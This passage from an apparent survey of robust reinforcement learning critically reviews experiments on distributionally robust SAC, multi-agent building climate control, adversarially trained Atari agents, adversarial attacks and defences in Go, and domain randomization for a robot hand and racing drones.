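| Pendulum | length, mass, gravity, sensor noise | 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1 | 0.5 | 35% better when length changed by 20% |
| Cartpole | random actions, sensor noise | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 0.75 | over 75% better at noise levels of 0.2 and 0.3 |
| LunarLander | engine power, wind | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 0.25 | 240 against less than 180 when power changed by 20% |
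| Reacher | sensor noise, joint damping | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | better at every noise level |
| HalfCheetah | stiffness and damping of the legs | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | above 6,300 against less than 5,950 as back-leg damping varied by up to 50% |

Cui and colleagues describe no test in which SAC matched DR-SAC throughout. The closest is LunarLander with wind, where DR-SAC had the highest average reward at most, but not all, wind strengths. DR-SAC's advantage in HalfCheetah was also modest, at about 6% in the damping test and no more than 10% when the front leg's stiffness changed.

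The paper's most prominent figure, a reward 9.8 times as high as SAC's, comes from LunarLander with engine power reduced by 30%. LunarLander scores can be negative, and a ratio becomes very large when the lower score is near zero. The scores at a 20% change, 240 versus under 180, are a better guide to the size of the benefit.

#### The radius and the tests

Cui and colleagues chose each radius by its results on the changed environments. On Pendulum, for example, they trained with ten radii and kept 0.5 because it had the best overall robustness. They made no equivalent choice for SAC. The averages come from 50 test episodes, and the paper does not report how many times they trained each algorithm, so readers cannot tell how much of DR-SAC's lead came from picking whichever policy happened to score best.

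Luck probably doesn't explain all of DR-SAC's lead, because each task used one radius for several kinds of change and DR-SAC led across nearly all of them. The results are reasonable evidence that some radius helps, but much weaker evidence that a designer could find it without seeing the test environments. Cui and colleagues could have checked this by choosing the Pendulum radius on changes in mass and then testing it on sensor noise.

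The choice of radius also put RFQI at a disadvantage. Cui and colleagues gave it the same radius as DR-SAC, 0.75, although DR-SAC's radius is a KL divergence and RFQI's is a total variation distance. In the stumbling example, a KL ball of that radius raises the chance of a stumble from 10% to as much as 60%, and a total variation ball raises it to as much as 85%. RFQI's low scores on Cartpole may therefore reflect a radius that was too large. In LunarLander with wind, RFQI did worse than FQI, its non-robust version, so training with a badly chosen ball may be worse than training without one.

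On Pendulum and HalfCheetah, RFQI and FQI both performed poorly even without any change to the environment, so RFQI's uncertainty set was probably not the cause. Cui and colleagues suggest that both algorithms stay too close to the actions in the dataset, many of which were random.

#### Where the robustness comes from

The standard simulators for Pendulum, Cartpole, Reacher and HalfCheetah have deterministic transitions. A KL ball around any of them therefore contains only the nominal environment, and the guarantee covers none of the changed lengths, masses or joints in these tests. DR-SAC avoids this problem because its ball surrounds the VAE, whose samples vary. A perfect VAE would return the same next state every time, leaving DR-SAC with nothing to be robust against, so the variation it trains on must come from the VAE's errors.

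Relying on the VAE's errors may still be useful, since Mankowitz and colleagues also got more robust policies from some learned models than from exact simulators. But it makes the radius hard to interpret, because the same radius permits larger changes when the VAE's samples are more varied. On Pendulum, DR-SAC outperformed SAC as long as the VAE had between 5 and 20 internal variables. When Cui and colleagues replaced the VAE with a normalizing flow, another type of generative model, training became unstable even in the nominal environment.

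Training on generated next states might also help without any worst-case objective. Training SAC on the VAE's samples with a radius of zero would have tested this, but the smallest radius Cui and colleagues report is 0.1.

DR-SAC also trains much faster than RFQI. On Cartpole, training took 4 minutes for DR-SAC, 2 for SAC and 93 for RFQI. DR-SAC is faster than RFQI mainly because its inner optimization takes 5 steps per update instead of 1,000. This matters to a designer who wants to compare several radii, because each one requires training a separate policy.

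### Heating and cooling a building in a new climate

In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested agents under changes in weather, using a building task from SustainGym, a collection of simulated energy problems. Each agent sets the heating or cooling of one zone every five minutes for a day. It observes the zone's temperature, the outdoor and ground temperatures, the sunshine, and the heat given off by the occupants. The agents share one reward, which penalizes energy use and departures from a target temperature.

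The agents train together but act separately. In value factorization, the algorithm learns a value for each agent's actions and combines them into a team value, so that each agent's best action is also part of the team's best joint action. Qu and colleagues used three existing versions. VDN adds the agents' values, QMIX combines them with a network in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's, and QTRAN learns the team's value separately and penalizes inconsistencies.

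Pessimism can break this coordination because the worst environment for one agent may not be the worst for the team. Qu and colleagues give an example with two agents and two environments. If each agent prepares for its own worst case, they choose a pair of actions that guarantees a team value of only 0.6, although two other pairs guarantee 0.7. Their method instead has every agent prepare for the environment that is worst for the team.

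They trained the policies in a single environment, Tucson, on days 1 to 200. The first experiment tested the policies on the same days in Tampa, Honolulu, El Paso, Seattle and New York. The second used days 400 to 600 in Tucson, and the third used days 400 to 600 in New York. The table gives results for the last two experiments, with standard errors over five training runs. A score of 1 would mean no penalties, and 0 corresponds to a total reward of −9,000.

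| Test | Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson, later days | nominal | 0.877 ± 0.012 | 0.895 ± 0.008 | 0.816 ± 0.036 |
| Tucson, later days | robust, total variation | 0.898 ± 0.008 | 0.916 ± 0.006 | 0.861 ± 0.006 |
| Tucson, later days | robust, contamination | 0.869 ± 0.013 | 0.911 ± 0.005 | 0.825 ± 0.028 |
| Tucson, later days | GroupDR, five cities | 0.624 ± 0.040 | 0.499 ± 0.022 | 0.508 ± 0.048 |
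| New York, later days | nominal | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.654 ± 0.066 |
| New York, later days | robust, total variation | 0.627 ± 0.049 | 0.520 ± 0.048 | 0.733 ± 0.026 |
| New York, later days | robust, contamination | 0.551 ± 0.039 | 0.500 ± 0.075 | 0.682 ± 0.026 |
| New York, later days | GroupDR, five cities | 0.624 ± 0.056 | 0.383 ± 0.053 | 0.520 ± 0.049 |

Training with a total variation ball beat nominal training in all six comparisons. The gain was about three standard errors for VDN in New York, about two for QMIX in Tucson, and less than one and a half in the other four. In New York, robust scores were higher than nominal scores by 43% for VDN, 9% for QMIX and 12% for QTRAN. These percentages depend on the arbitrary figure of 9,000 in the scoring. Measured as a reduction in the total penalty, the gains were 33%, 8% and 23%.

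Qu and colleagues report that the robust versions also outperformed nominal training in the first experiment. They add that robust training sometimes improved scores in the training environment. In those cases, part of the advantage in other cities may have come from better learning in general rather than a smaller loss when the climate changed.

#### Training on several cities

GroupDR, the comparison method that trained on several environments, used data from every city except New York. It estimates the worst reward across the cities, then trains the agents on episodes from all five. Despite the broader training data, it scored below the total variation version in five of the six comparisons and about the same in the other (0.624 and 0.627 for VDN in New York).

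This is weak evidence against training on varied environments. GroupDR also did badly in Tucson, one of its training cities, where its scores were 0.25 to 0.40 below those of nominal training, so it may simply have learned a poor policy. Its designers built it for VDN only, and Qu and colleagues extended it to QMIX and QTRAN. They did not test plain domain randomization over the five cities, which would have been a more informative comparison.

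#### A radius chosen in other cities

Qu and colleagues chose the radius by training in Tucson and validating in Tampa and Honolulu. Tampa and Honolulu are also test cities in the first experiment, so the results there are not independent of the choice of radius. The validation did not include the later days in Tucson and New York, so the second and third experiments are a fairer test than DR-SAC's. A designer with data from a few other places could follow the same procedure. However, Qu and colleagues did not tune any setting of the nominal versions on other climates.

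Qu and colleagues don't give the radii used for the building, and they show the effect of varying the radius only in the video game StarCraft II, where the test added noise to each agent's view of the enemy's position. As the radius grew, the improvement in win rate over nominal training rose and then fell. They explain that a small radius prepares the agents for the change, while a large one makes them too cautious.

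A simpler explanation is possible, because the StarCraft experiments used the contamination set, in which the next state follows the nominal model with probability 1 − ρ and can be anything otherwise. With a fail state worth zero, the training target is exactly the ordinary one with the discount factor multiplied by 1 − ρ, even when the environment is random. Changing the radius ρ therefore only changes how far ahead the agents plan. In the building task, a radius of 0.01 would shorten the planning horizon from about a day to about six hours. Nominal agents with a lower discount factor would have been the same algorithm, so the contamination results can't show that robustness helps beyond shortening the planning horizon.

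The fail state also fits the building poorly. Every reward there is zero or negative, so zero is the best possible value, not the worst. Multiplying a negative future value by 1 − ρ makes future penalties look smaller, whereas a cautious method would make them look larger. Adding a constant to every training reward would correct this, but Qu and colleagues describe only rescaling the final scores. The total variation version relies on the same assumption, although it also gives less weight to the best of the nominal outcomes.

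#### How real is the shift?

The building is simulated using physical equations for how heat moves between zones, and the same kind of model produces both the training and the test results. The outdoor temperatures and sunshine represent real cities, but Qu and colleagues do not state whether they were recorded in particular years or constructed to represent typical weather. At most, the experiments test a simulated building under recorded weather, without the leaking windows, faulty thermostats or unexpected occupants that a controller would meet in a real building.

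The seasonal change may also be smaller than its name suggests. If the days are consecutive calendar days, days 400 to 600 are days 35 to 235 of the second year, most of which fall in the same part of the year as the training days. Consistent with this, nominal policies scored 0.82 to 0.90 on the later days in Tucson but only 0.44 to 0.65 on the same days in New York. The change of city was therefore the harder test, and it also showed the largest gain from robust training.

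## Adversarially trained game players facing a different change

Atari agents allow an unusually clean test of robustness to a different kind of change, because the changes they are trained to withstand have an exact numerical limit. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested agents trained to withstand tiny changes to individual pixels on brightened, blurred, rotated and shifted images. The training gave almost no protection, and under slight changes in brightness an adversarially trained agent did much worse than an ordinary one. A later test by another group gave mixed results. In the board game Go, defended programs beat the opponents they had been prepared for but lost to newly trained ones.

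### A limit on every pixel

An Atari agent typically sees the game as a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, and chooses a joystick action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a set B(s) for each image s, containing every image in which no pixel differs from s by more than a limit ε. Researchers call a change within this limit a norm-bounded perturbation. For Atari, ε is 1/255 of the brightness range, or one grey level.

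A change this small can still do harm because it can affect all 7,056 pixels at once. Suppose every pixel had equal weight in the agent's estimate of an action's value. If each pixel moved up or down by one level at random, most of the effects would cancel. If an adversary chose each direction to do harm, the effects would add up, and the total would be 84 times the typical total from random changes (84 is the square root of 7,056).

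The agents in these studies are versions of DQN, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action and takes the action with the highest one, written a\*. Zhang and colleagues' method, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

penalty = the larger of −c and the highest Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) over all images ŝ in B(s) and all actions a other than a\*

Here c is a small positive constant. Suppose the agent assigns a value of 5.0 to moving its paddle up and 4.9 to moving it down, and some allowed change to the pixels swaps the two values. The penalty is then 0.1, and training adjusts the network until the value of "up" exceeds that of "down" by at least c for every image in the set.

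SA-DQN therefore trains the agent to keep the same action when the image changes, instead of directly maximizing its worst-case return. If no action changes, the return doesn't change either. One version of the training searches for the most harmful image in the allowed set, and another calculates an upper limit on the harm that any image in the set could do. This calculation can also certify an action by proving that no allowed change to the image would alter the action.

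The table gives average scores for the version that uses the calculation, with and without a strong search for harmful pixel changes.

| Game | DQN, clean | DQN, attacked | SA-DQN, clean | SA-DQN, attacked | SA-DQN actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |

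Under attack, DQN's score in Pong fell from perfect to the worst possible, while SA-DQN's did not fall. In RoadRunner, a fourth game, Zhang and colleagues could certify only 47.5% of SA-DQN's actions, but the attack did not lower its score. Adding attacked images to DQN's training data did not work, as that agent scored 10.1 in Pong without an attack and −21 with one.

### Brighter, blurred and tilted images

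In Pong and BankHeist, Korkmaz compared two kinds of adversarially trained agent with ordinary agents trained using Double DQN, a slightly improved form of DQN. One kind used Zhang and colleagues' method. The other used RADIAL, which calculates the range of values each action could have within the pixel limit and penalizes overlap between a good action's range and a worse one's. Korkmaz also tested ordinary agents in JamesBond, Riverraid and TimePilot.

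The changes did not depend on the agent, and their sizes varied by game:

- brightness and contrast, which multiplied each pixel by 1.7 in Pong or 1.2 in BankHeist and then added 40;
- a blur, which replaced each pixel with the median of a block of 3 by 3 pixels in Pong or 5 by 5 in BankHeist;
- a rotation of 3 degrees in Pong or 1.4 in BankHeist;
- a shift of one or two pixels in each direction;
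- a change of perspective, which moved the corners of the image by up to 3 pixels in Pong or 1 in BankHeist;
- artifacts like those in a compressed JPEG file.

All of these far exceed the one-level limit. Moving the image by one pixel can replace the edge of a white paddle with dark background, a difference of perhaps a hundred levels or more.

Korkmaz measured the damage as a share of the score an agent could lose:

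loss = (clean score − changed score) / (clean score − lowest possible score)

The table gives this loss in percent.

| Change | BankHeist, SA-DQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | BankHeist, ordinary | Pong, SA-DQN | Pong, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 88 | 96 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compression | 96 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Perspective | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
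| Blur | 0.3 | 99 | 98 | 81 | 90 | 100 |
| Rotation | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Shift | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Adversarial training clearly helped against only one change, blur, and the large benefit there was limited to SA-DQN in BankHeist. In the other tests, nearly every agent lost nearly all of its score. Korkmaz used the same sizes of change as in the tests of ordinary agents, which lost almost all of their scores at those sizes. The results therefore can't show that the adversarially trained agents were worse, although they could have shown that they were much better.

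The evidence that adversarial training did harm comes from a further test, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes. When Korkmaz added between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness, the adversarially trained agent lost almost all of its score, while the ordinary agent lost very little. Korkmaz reports that adversarially trained agents were also less robust across wide ranges of contrast, rotation and compression.

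However, brightness is not purely a shift in kind, because the training set B(s) includes the image in which every pixel is one level brighter. If pixels run from 0 to 255, as the size of the added numbers suggests, adding 3.1 is a larger version of a change the agent had trained on. The agent therefore failed just outside its training set, where one might expect the training to help most. Rotating or moving the image is a better example of a shift in kind, because it moves the objects in the image, which no one-level change can do.

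Korkmaz calls the changes imperceptible, based on a measure of visual similarity that uses the internal activity of an image-recognition network. By this measure, a rotated Pong image is closer to the original (0.10) than one with an optimized adversarial perturbation (0.61). But the Pong brightness setting would change a pixel of brightness 100 to 210, which a person would surely notice. Whether the change is visible matters little for transfer to a real camera, and a person could still play Pong on a screen tilted by 3 degrees.

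### Where the sensitivity went

Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial training shifts an agent's sensitivity from one kind of change to others instead of removing it. The main evidence comes from an earlier paper, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), which compared ordinary and SA-DQN agents in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. For each agent, Korkmaz found the smallest pixel change that altered its action and used a Fourier transform to split that change into patterns of different spatial frequency. High-frequency patterns alternate between light and dark from one pixel to the next, while low-frequency patterns vary gradually across the image. A uniform change in brightness has a frequency of zero.

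For adversarially trained agents, the smallest harmful changes had more of their energy at low frequencies. These agents may therefore be more sensitive to broad, smooth changes, which would fit their failure when the whole screen became slightly brighter.

These smallest changes were all within the one-level limit, so even the adversarially trained agents had weak points inside their set. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' certificates, which apply to particular actions of particular trained agents. In RoadRunner, more than half of their agent's actions had no certificate.

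The frequency explanation fits only some of the later results. Blur removes fine detail, so an agent that relies less on it should tolerate blur better, as SA-DQN did. Compression also removes fine detail, but SA-DQN lost 96% of its score in BankHeist when Korkmaz compressed the images. The Fourier study measured tiny optimized changes, not large natural ones, so it shows only that the two kinds of agent have different weak points.

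In another experiment in the 2021 paper, Korkmaz set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded how much the resulting choice of action reduced the agent's estimated value. Korkmaz summarized each map of these losses by dividing the sum of its absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares. If the sensitivity is spread evenly over n pixels and is zero elsewhere, this ratio is √n, so its square is roughly the number of pixels that matter. In Pong, the ratio was 49.8 for the ordinary agent and 1.95 for the adversarially trained one, equivalent to about 2,480 and 4 pixels. In BankHeist, the equivalents are about 1,475 and 24. By this measure, adversarial training left the agent sensitive to only a few places on the screen. A second map, based on changes in action probabilities, had almost the same ratio for both kinds of agent.

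*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) reports a similar pattern from a different method, in which Korkmaz searched for directions of change that affect many game images alike. Adversarially trained agents still had such directions, but in different parts of the screen than ordinary agents did. The adversarially trained agents' sensitivity also varied much more from moment to moment in RoadRunner and Freeway.

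### A second test, with mixed results

Zhang and colleagues guaranteed protection only within their pixel limit, so Korkmaz's results with rotated images do not contradict the guarantee. The criticism applies to anyone who takes the guarantee as evidence of general robustness. Zhang and colleagues come close to doing so when they suggest that such training could also benefit agents in real-world settings, where sensor readings contain errors.

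At least one independent study has tested the claim that adversarial training makes agents perform worse under natural changes. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied four of Korkmaz's changes to DQN, SA-DQN and a newer defence called DMBP. Without any change, DQN scored 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

| Change | Pong, DQN | Pong, SA-DQN | Pong, DMBP | Freeway, DQN | Freeway, SA-DQN | Freeway, DMBP |
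|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

SA-DQN did better than DQN in five of the eight comparisons, equally well in one, and worse in two, which were the rotated and shifted images in Freeway. Part of the gap in Freeway may come from a lower starting point, since Zhang and colleagues' SA-DQN agent scored 30 there without any change. SA-DQN's largest advantage came under changed brightness and contrast in Pong, the type of change for which Korkmaz had reported the clearest harm. Both results can be right, because this test used only one brightness setting per game, while Korkmaz varied the strength. Together they suggest that adversarial training within a pixel limit does not reliably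 protect against natural changes, and that whether it does harm depends on the game and on the type and size of the change.

DMBP did much better than both. It uses a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to remove noise from images, to reconstruct the true image from the agent's recent observations before the agent acts. With a diffusion model trained only on clean images, so that the changes were new to it, the agent scored 14.6 to 20 out of 21 in Pong. An agent can therefore cope with a new kind of change, although this one does so by repairing its input and not through worst-case training. For 3-degree rotations and larger image shifts, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model on randomly rotated or shifted images, a form of domain randomization. The agent then scored 20 and 18.8, but those changes were no longer new to the model.

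*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) presents DP-DQN, a related method that combines a diffusion model with worst-case training. In Sun and colleagues' Freeway tests, DP-DQN scored 30.0 under an attack limited to one grey level and 27.2 when the image was rotated by 1 degree. The rotation changed 27% of its actions, while the attack changed 3.5%.

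Other recent work on robust agents has mostly tested them on the same kind of change used in training. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) trains Atari agents with a limit of 1/255 and tests them at 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255, a shift in degree. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains new attackers against each agent but keeps the standard limits, and reports the agents that did best under those attacks.

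Agents can lose robustness even when only the strength of the attack changes. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained against attacks of one fixed strength were robust at that strength but not at much smaller or larger ones. Training at random strengths made agents robust over a wider range, and the paper's own method, which adapts the attacks during training, did better still.

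### How an opponent differs from a change in the weather

A natural change, such as different lighting in a room, doesn't depend on the policy that faces it, but an opponent can study a finished policy and look for the situations it handles worst. Suppose a Go program misjudges a type of position that comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000. Against ordinary players, it would lose at most 0.01% of its games because of this flaw, but an opponent that can steer the game towards that position may win most of its games against the program.

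With DMBP, a PPO agent scored 20.8 in Pong under a norm-bounded attack, but −12.3 and −20.0 when Sun and colleagues tested it against two versions of an adversary that replaces the image with a realistic but false one. This test is very severe, because an agent that sees the ball in the wrong place is unlikely to hit it.

Go removes that difficulty because both players see the true board and the opponent can make only legal moves. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, and about 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against a KataGo network using 4,096 visits per move. It exploited KataGo's misjudgment of large ring-shaped groups of stones, but was otherwise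 so weak that amateurs could beat it.

### Three defences in Go

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix this weakness. KataGo's developer had already begun using the simplest one in December 2022, starting 0.08% of the program's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-written positions with ring-shaped groups. The resulting program never lost to the original opponent.

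For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the opponent and the rest against itself. With enough search, the final version lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the opponents it had trained against.

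The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patches, and this might have explained its trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players when given enough search. They did not train it against the attack, so attacking it tests whether the weakness comes from the type of network.

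They then trained new opponents against each finished program. The table gives the opponents' win rates.

| Defence | New opponent's method | Program's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | a different weakness | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
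| Nine rounds | ring, last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | ring, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | ring, separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

New opponents beat every defence, and they often took little computing power to train. The one that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. The last opponent in the series took 26%.

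The defences did make the programs harder to beat. The separately trained opponent's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions, whereas the original opponent had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at that level of search. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power compared with finding a new one. In the nine-round series, training the opponents took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. They suggest that a program trained against a large enough variety of attacks might become fully robust, but that finding those attacks would require methods that use much less computing power.

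Most of the winning methods were variations on the ring, with a different size, position or arrangement of stones inside it. These are close to shifts in degree, and Tseng and colleagues note that a human player could handle all the variations about equally well. KataGo had learned to handle the examples it had seen without learning the general rule. The opponent with a 91% win rate used a method closer to a shift in kind. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit and then run into a rule against repeating earlier positions.

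The Go results can't predict how often a robust walking robot will fall on an unfamiliar floor, because no opponent chooses the floor to exploit the robot's weaknesses. They are more relevant to robots that might face deliberate interference. They also show that a high score against a training adversary can come from learning that adversary's habits, as Vinitsky and colleagues found with simulated robots. The original opponent, which had trained against a different program, still beat the vision transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, although the transformer had never played against it before, which is another reason for caution about such scores.

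## A robot hand and racing quadcopters: what happened without randomization

In experiments with a robot hand at OpenAI and with two racing drones, policies trained in a single simulator failed almost completely on the hardware, while policies trained on varied simulators worked. The successful policies were all trained with domain randomization, which maximizes average return, so the results are strong evidence for training on varied simulators but weak evidence about worst-case training. Other drones have flown well without randomization after their designers measured them carefully.

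### Turning a block

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used a physical Shadow Hand, the robot hand that Mankowitz and colleagues later simulated, in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*. The hand must turn a block on its palm to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a target orientation, and then it gets a new target. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target or reaches 50 targets. The score is the number of targets reached.

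The simulator was only a rough copy of the hand. It applied torque directly to the joints, whereas tendons pull the real ones, and it treated soft contacts as rigid. Andrychowicz and colleagues randomized three groups of things in training:

- physics, including masses (0.5 to 1.5 times the original values), friction (0.7 to 1.3 times), joint damping (0.3 to 3 times), the size of the block (within 5%) and gravity;
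- unmodelled effects, including slack in the joints, noisy motor commands, tracking markers that froze for a second, and commands that reached some motors about 80 milliseconds late;
- observation noise, meaning errors in the measured positions of the fingertips and the block.

The unmodelled effects also included small random pushes on the block. These represented missing physics in general rather than a particular fault in the simulator, since a policy that can recover from an arbitrary push may also recover when the block moves unexpectedly for other reasons.

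Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained one policy with everything randomized, one with nothing randomized, and three with one group of randomizations left out of each. They ran each policy for 10 trials on the same hand, alternating between policies in case the hand changed during the tests. The last column of the table shows how often the fully randomized policy scored higher when each of its trials is compared with each trial of the other policy. Ties count as half, so 50% would mean no difference.

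| Training | Median | Mean | Lowest and highest | Pairs won by full randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 13 | 18.8 | 1, 50 | |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 1, 45 | 54% |
| No physics randomization | 2 | 3.5 | 1, 7 | 82% |
| No unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 | 0, 16 | 85% |
| Nothing randomized | 0 | 1.1 | 0, 6 | 94% |

The policy trained without the unmodelled effects gives the best evidence on kinds of change that were absent from training. Its training varied masses, friction and damping widely but left out the real hand's slack and delays. It reached a median of only 2 targets, so varying one set of properties gave little protection against changes in others.

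Leaving out observation noise made little difference because the motion-capture system that tracked the block was very precise. When cameras tracked the block instead, leaving out the noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5. The value of randomizing a property therefore depends on how much the real system differs from the simulator in that property.

Even the fully randomized policy did much worse on the real hand, with a median of 13 compared with 50 in simulation. It also took about 100 years of simulated experience to train, whereas a policy without randomization needed about 3 to do equally well in its own simulator. With a ball in place of the block, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not randomized anything related to rolling.

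The experiment used only one policy per condition, which matters little for the gap between 13 and 0 but could matter for the smaller gaps.

Domain randomization may not fully explain the transfer, because the policy also had a memory. Two policies without memory, trained with the same randomization, reached medians of 3.5 and 3 on the real hand, although the group ran those trials at different times. In simulation, the memory's contents after five seconds predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. The policy therefore seems to have been partly adaptive.

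### Widening the ranges automatically

When the OpenAI group ran its 2018 policy again a year later, the mean score had fallen from 18.8 to 4.0. The group had changed the hand in the meantime, for example by extending the rubber on its fingertips. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, wanted a method that would not need months of manual tuning to match the hardware. Their automatic domain randomization works as follows:

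1. Training starts in one simulator, with values measured on the real robot.
2. In some episodes, the algorithm sets one parameter to the upper or lower end of its current range and draws the others at random. It records how many targets the policy reaches.
3. After enough of these episodes, it averages the results for that end of the range. If the average is above a set threshold, the end moves outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, the end moves inwards.
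4. In all other episodes, the algorithm draws every parameter from its current range.

By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the block's size by about 16% in either direction. The overall width of the ranges is measured as the average of log(upper end − lower end) over all parameters.

The table compares scores on the block task. Each policy ran 500 trials in simulation, in environments drawn from ranges much like the 2018 ones, and 10 trials on the physical hand. The figures after ± are standard errors.

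| Policy | Width | Mean in simulation | Mean on the hand | Median on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, run again | | 33.8 | 4.0 ± 1.7 | 2 |
| New policy, 2018 ranges | −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 12.5 |
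| Automatic, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 42 |

The fairest comparison is between the new policy with the 2018 ranges and the "large" policy with automatic ranges, because both trained for about 14 days with the same settings. The automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide on average. The two policies did about equally well in simulated tests within the 2018 ranges, but on the physical hand the "large" policy reached 13.3 targets and the other reached 2.7, a difference of nearly three standard errors.

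The other rows are weaker evidence that wider ranges help. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots from a single training run, so the later ones had also trained for longer. The XL and XXL policies were also trained with more computing power.

Automatic domain randomization slightly resembles worst-case training because the policy also learns from episodes at the ends of each range, which gives extreme values more weight than a purely random draw would. But training still maximizes an average, and the algorithm tests one extreme at a time without searching for the most harmful combination. Akkaya and colleagues also included a disturbance they call adversarial, which they generated using neural networks with random weights. Unlike the adversary in RARL, these networks were not trained to reduce the policy's performance.

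### The Rubik's cube

For the cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the hand had to carry them out. Each trial began with a solved cube, which the hand had to scramble with a fixed sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. By symmetry, this is as hard as solving a cube scrambled in the same way. Akkaya and colleagues ran 10 trials per policy.

The best policy completed an average of 26.8 of the 43 steps. It got at least halfway in 6 trials and finished the sequence in 2. With so few trials, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. These tests used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When cameras had to supply this information too, the hand got halfway twice and never finished.

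A policy trained with the 2018 ranges averaged 1.8 steps, and one trained with automatic ranges for the same length of time averaged 3.8. Neither got halfway in any trial. The best policy had trained for several months. Akkaya and colleagues reported no cube policy trained without randomization, but they tested the image network that located the cube. A network trained without randomized images had an average error in the cube's orientation of 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. A network trained with them had errors of 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

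Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the hand in ways absent from training. They put a rubber glove on it, strapped some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several face turns and flips under each disturbance. This result is encouraging because these are mostly shifts in kind. But the team did not measure how much performance fell or try the same disturbances on a policy trained with narrower randomization ranges, so we can't conclude that wide randomization was why the hand coped.

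The results for a broken joint come only from simulation, over 10,000 runs. When a random joint stopped working partway through a run, the policy's failure rate rose sharply and then gradually fell. When the joint was broken from the start, the policy improved during the run but never did as well as with an intact hand.

### Two drones at four levels of randomization

The experiments with the hand compared different kinds of randomization. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) instead varied the amount of randomization in *One Net to Rule Them All*, using two quadcopters (drones with four rotors) called the 3-inch and the 5-inch. The drones had to fly repeatedly through seven gates arranged in a figure of eight. The policy, a small neural network, sent commands directly to the motors.

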